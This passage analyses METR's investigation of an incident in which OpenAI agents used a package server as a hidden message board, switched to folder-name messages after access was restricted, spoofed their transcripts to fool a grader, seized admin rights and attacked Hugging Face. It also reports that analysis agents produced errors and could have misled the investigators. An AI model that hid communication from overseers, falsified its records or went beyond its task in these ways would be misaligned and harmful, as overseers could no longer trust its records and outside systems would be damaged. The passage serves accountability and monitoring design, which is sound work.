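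Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. Responders to the alert of 27 June found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. They had the information a violation report would contain, but decided that the run could continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that its incident leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July. A better detector would have made little difference at that point, but a written rule requiring somebody to stop any run in which isolated agents communicate might have helped more.

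### When a folder name counts as a message

Such a rule is hard to write. The agents had permission to use the server to install software, but in May they also used it to leave each other notes in files. After OpenAI restricted access in early July, the agents put their messages in folder names instead. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), this required only the minimal permissions needed to install a package.

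Each of these requests could have looked to a policy engine like an ordinary request for software. A rule against communication between agents in separate runs would have applied only if a constitutive norm counted creating a folder with a certain kind of name as sending a message. An engineer who had seen only the notes from May would probably have written "writing a file for another agent counts as communicating", and the July messages would have passed. METR notes that people have also reported improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, and links to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests.

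METR had to write definitions of this kind after the event. The copy of the server's storage contained about 20 million entries. The agents had begun their messages with "zz", so METR treated the roughly 1.2 million entries with this prefix as messages or pieces of files. It reassembled them into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. An OpenAI researcher and METR also checked the 18.8 million entries that this definition left out. These did not appear to be intentional communication, though most seemed related to cheating.

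A stricter or looser definition could change a finding considerably. METR reports that at least 20 per cent of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the grading, were about 50 per cent. The agents' actions were the same in both cases. METR explains the difference, so a reader can choose between the figures or dispute both, as with the one-metre limit at the red light.

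### What the investigators could reconstruct

METR's second main source was about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent. The investigators matched messages to the actions that produced them and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The transcripts also let the investigators trace how the attack grew out of a joint project to understand the grading program.

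The matching was necessary partly because OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package server. A log that identified users only by those credentials could not have shown which agent had written a message. Two months earlier, the joint advisory had recommended giving every agent a distinct cryptographic identity, mainly for security. Distinct identities would also have made this part of the investigation easier.

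The transcripts gave the approximate start and end of each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing capacity. METR estimated the times itself and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The estimates were good enough for a timeline of the attack, but they might not settle a dispute about which of two agents acted first.

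The record was incomplete because resets of the agents' working environments had erased some recent activity and an unknown share of the transcripts ended too early. To measure the loss, METR took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action behind each. It concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. Checking one record against another is a useful way to measure the gaps in any log, but it can't detect an event that both records omit, and METR knows that agents also passed some information through outside services.

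METR does not know why a large number of runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July. It also did not investigate how training had led to the behaviour, because it had agreed with OpenAI to leave that question out.

### Agents that tampered with their own records

The agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the permitted method. Some therefore developed ways to run one command while their transcript showed another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment, but METR could not rule out subtler ones, because successful tampering would leave little evidence.

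In the cases METR saw, the agents tried to deceive the automatic grader and gave no sign of trying to mislead people. OpenAI hadn't set up the check the agents expected. They tampered with the record because they expected to be judged by it, and an agent has the same reason to tamper with any record used to hold it accountable. A car that learned from its violation reports could have a similar incentive to alter them.

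A hash chain would not have exposed the false outputs, because they were already false when they entered the transcript. The chain would have preserved "SPOOFTEST" unchanged, like any other entry. Detecting the substitution requires a second recorder outside the agent's reach, such as one that logs each command on the machine that runs it. The advisory's recommendation of independent monitoring systems fits this case well.

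The message board is a better case for hash chains. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that stored its contents by 19 July, and OpenAI copied those contents on 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt, and it thinks material changes are unlikely. With a chain of hashes and an hourly copy of the latest one outside the agents' reach, the investigators could have tested whether messages had been changed instead of estimating how likely that was. They could at least have checked whether the entries from 8 to 13 July were altered after the agents gained those rights.

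METR used the agents' written reasoning to explain why they joined the attack, and the agents seemed uninterested in falsifying it. Many recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. As with the speeding taxi, reasons written at the time are better evidence than reasons given later. But models often leave out what influenced them, so an agent may have had a bad motive that its transcript doesn't show.

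### The rule existed only in the instructions

The agents' prompt contained a relevant rule to use one specified weakness in the target program, along with a warning that any other approach would fail. Nothing checked the agents' conduct against this rule while they were working. The server and the network had technical restrictions, which varied by workload, but these controlled connections and were unrelated to the rule.

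In OpenAI's account of how it detected and investigated the activity, the evidence consists of alerts, preserved files and credentials, with no machine-readable norm base. METR compared the transcripts with the instructions in English. This was enough for an intrusion into another company's systems, which anyone could see was forbidden without a derivation. The lack of written rules mattered more on 27 June, when the responders had to decide whether unexpected communication between agents was a curiosity or a reason to stop the run.

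A norm base would also have helped sort the agents. Some attacked Hugging Face, some only read messages, and others used the board to work on the intended solution to their task, though they were not supposed to work together. METR describes these groups with categories it devised during the investigation. If OpenAI had separate rules on communication, tampering and outside access, each report could have listed the rules an agent broke, and METR could have counted violations of each.

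The AI Act's logging duties would probably not have applied to these runs, even if they had taken effect on the original dates. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Too much to read

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens (pieces of words), too many to read in full, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. This took an estimated $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free of charge. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators also could not check in full.

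The analysis contained errors that took some time to notice. One agent initially left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR says it can't rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading.

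Short structured records have a strong practical advantage because a court can read them in full. The derivation for the right turn on red has eight lines, and a traffic court can read all of them. An affected person could not pay for a search through 1,300 transcripts, and a court would need an expert to judge whether the search was reliable. But a structured record contains only what somebody thought to include. The Hugging Face investigators learned about the folder names and the false outputs because they had the raw material, so an operator would want to keep both the structured records and the raw material, at least for a while.

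### Who may read the logs, and for how long

OpenAI decided who could investigate and what they could ask. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the outside researchers could look only at the days around the intrusion. METR's review formally covered the period from 26 June, but almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. Its remit covered seven questions and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans for improvement. It also excluded the agents' attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, so METR can't say whether agents managed to alter their transcripts after that date.

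OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment. It admits that it considered how its wording might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its findings. Bovens's forum can question an actor and pass judgement on its conduct. METR could do some of this, but only on questions OpenAI had accepted, and it had no power to impose consequences.

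Before this investigation, METR had published a list of questions that an independent inquiry should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these included whether particular training runs had produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought an inquiry of this scope could take weeks or months. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not cover either question.

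In the comments on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The reader suggested that lawmakers should consider requiring this for incidents above a certain severity. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent and stressed that OpenAI had been forthcoming, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and inviting the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data. Both views can be right, because OpenAI was unusually cooperative but other companies can refuse to do the same.

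Article 21 of the AI Act offers a partial solution by letting authorities demand the automatic logs of a high-risk system from its provider, as long as they give reasons. The article gives no such right to the person affected, who would have to persuade an authority to ask or rely on other law, such as her right to a copy of her personal data. Making the logs fully public would be a poor alternative, because such logs contain credentials, private data and, in this case, working attack methods.

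How long logs are kept can decide a case, because entries may be deleted before anyone argues over who can see them. The access to a Medicare portal in June 2026 became public only in September. By then, a log with a 90-day limit could have lost its first entries, while the six-month retention period in the AI Act would have preserved them.
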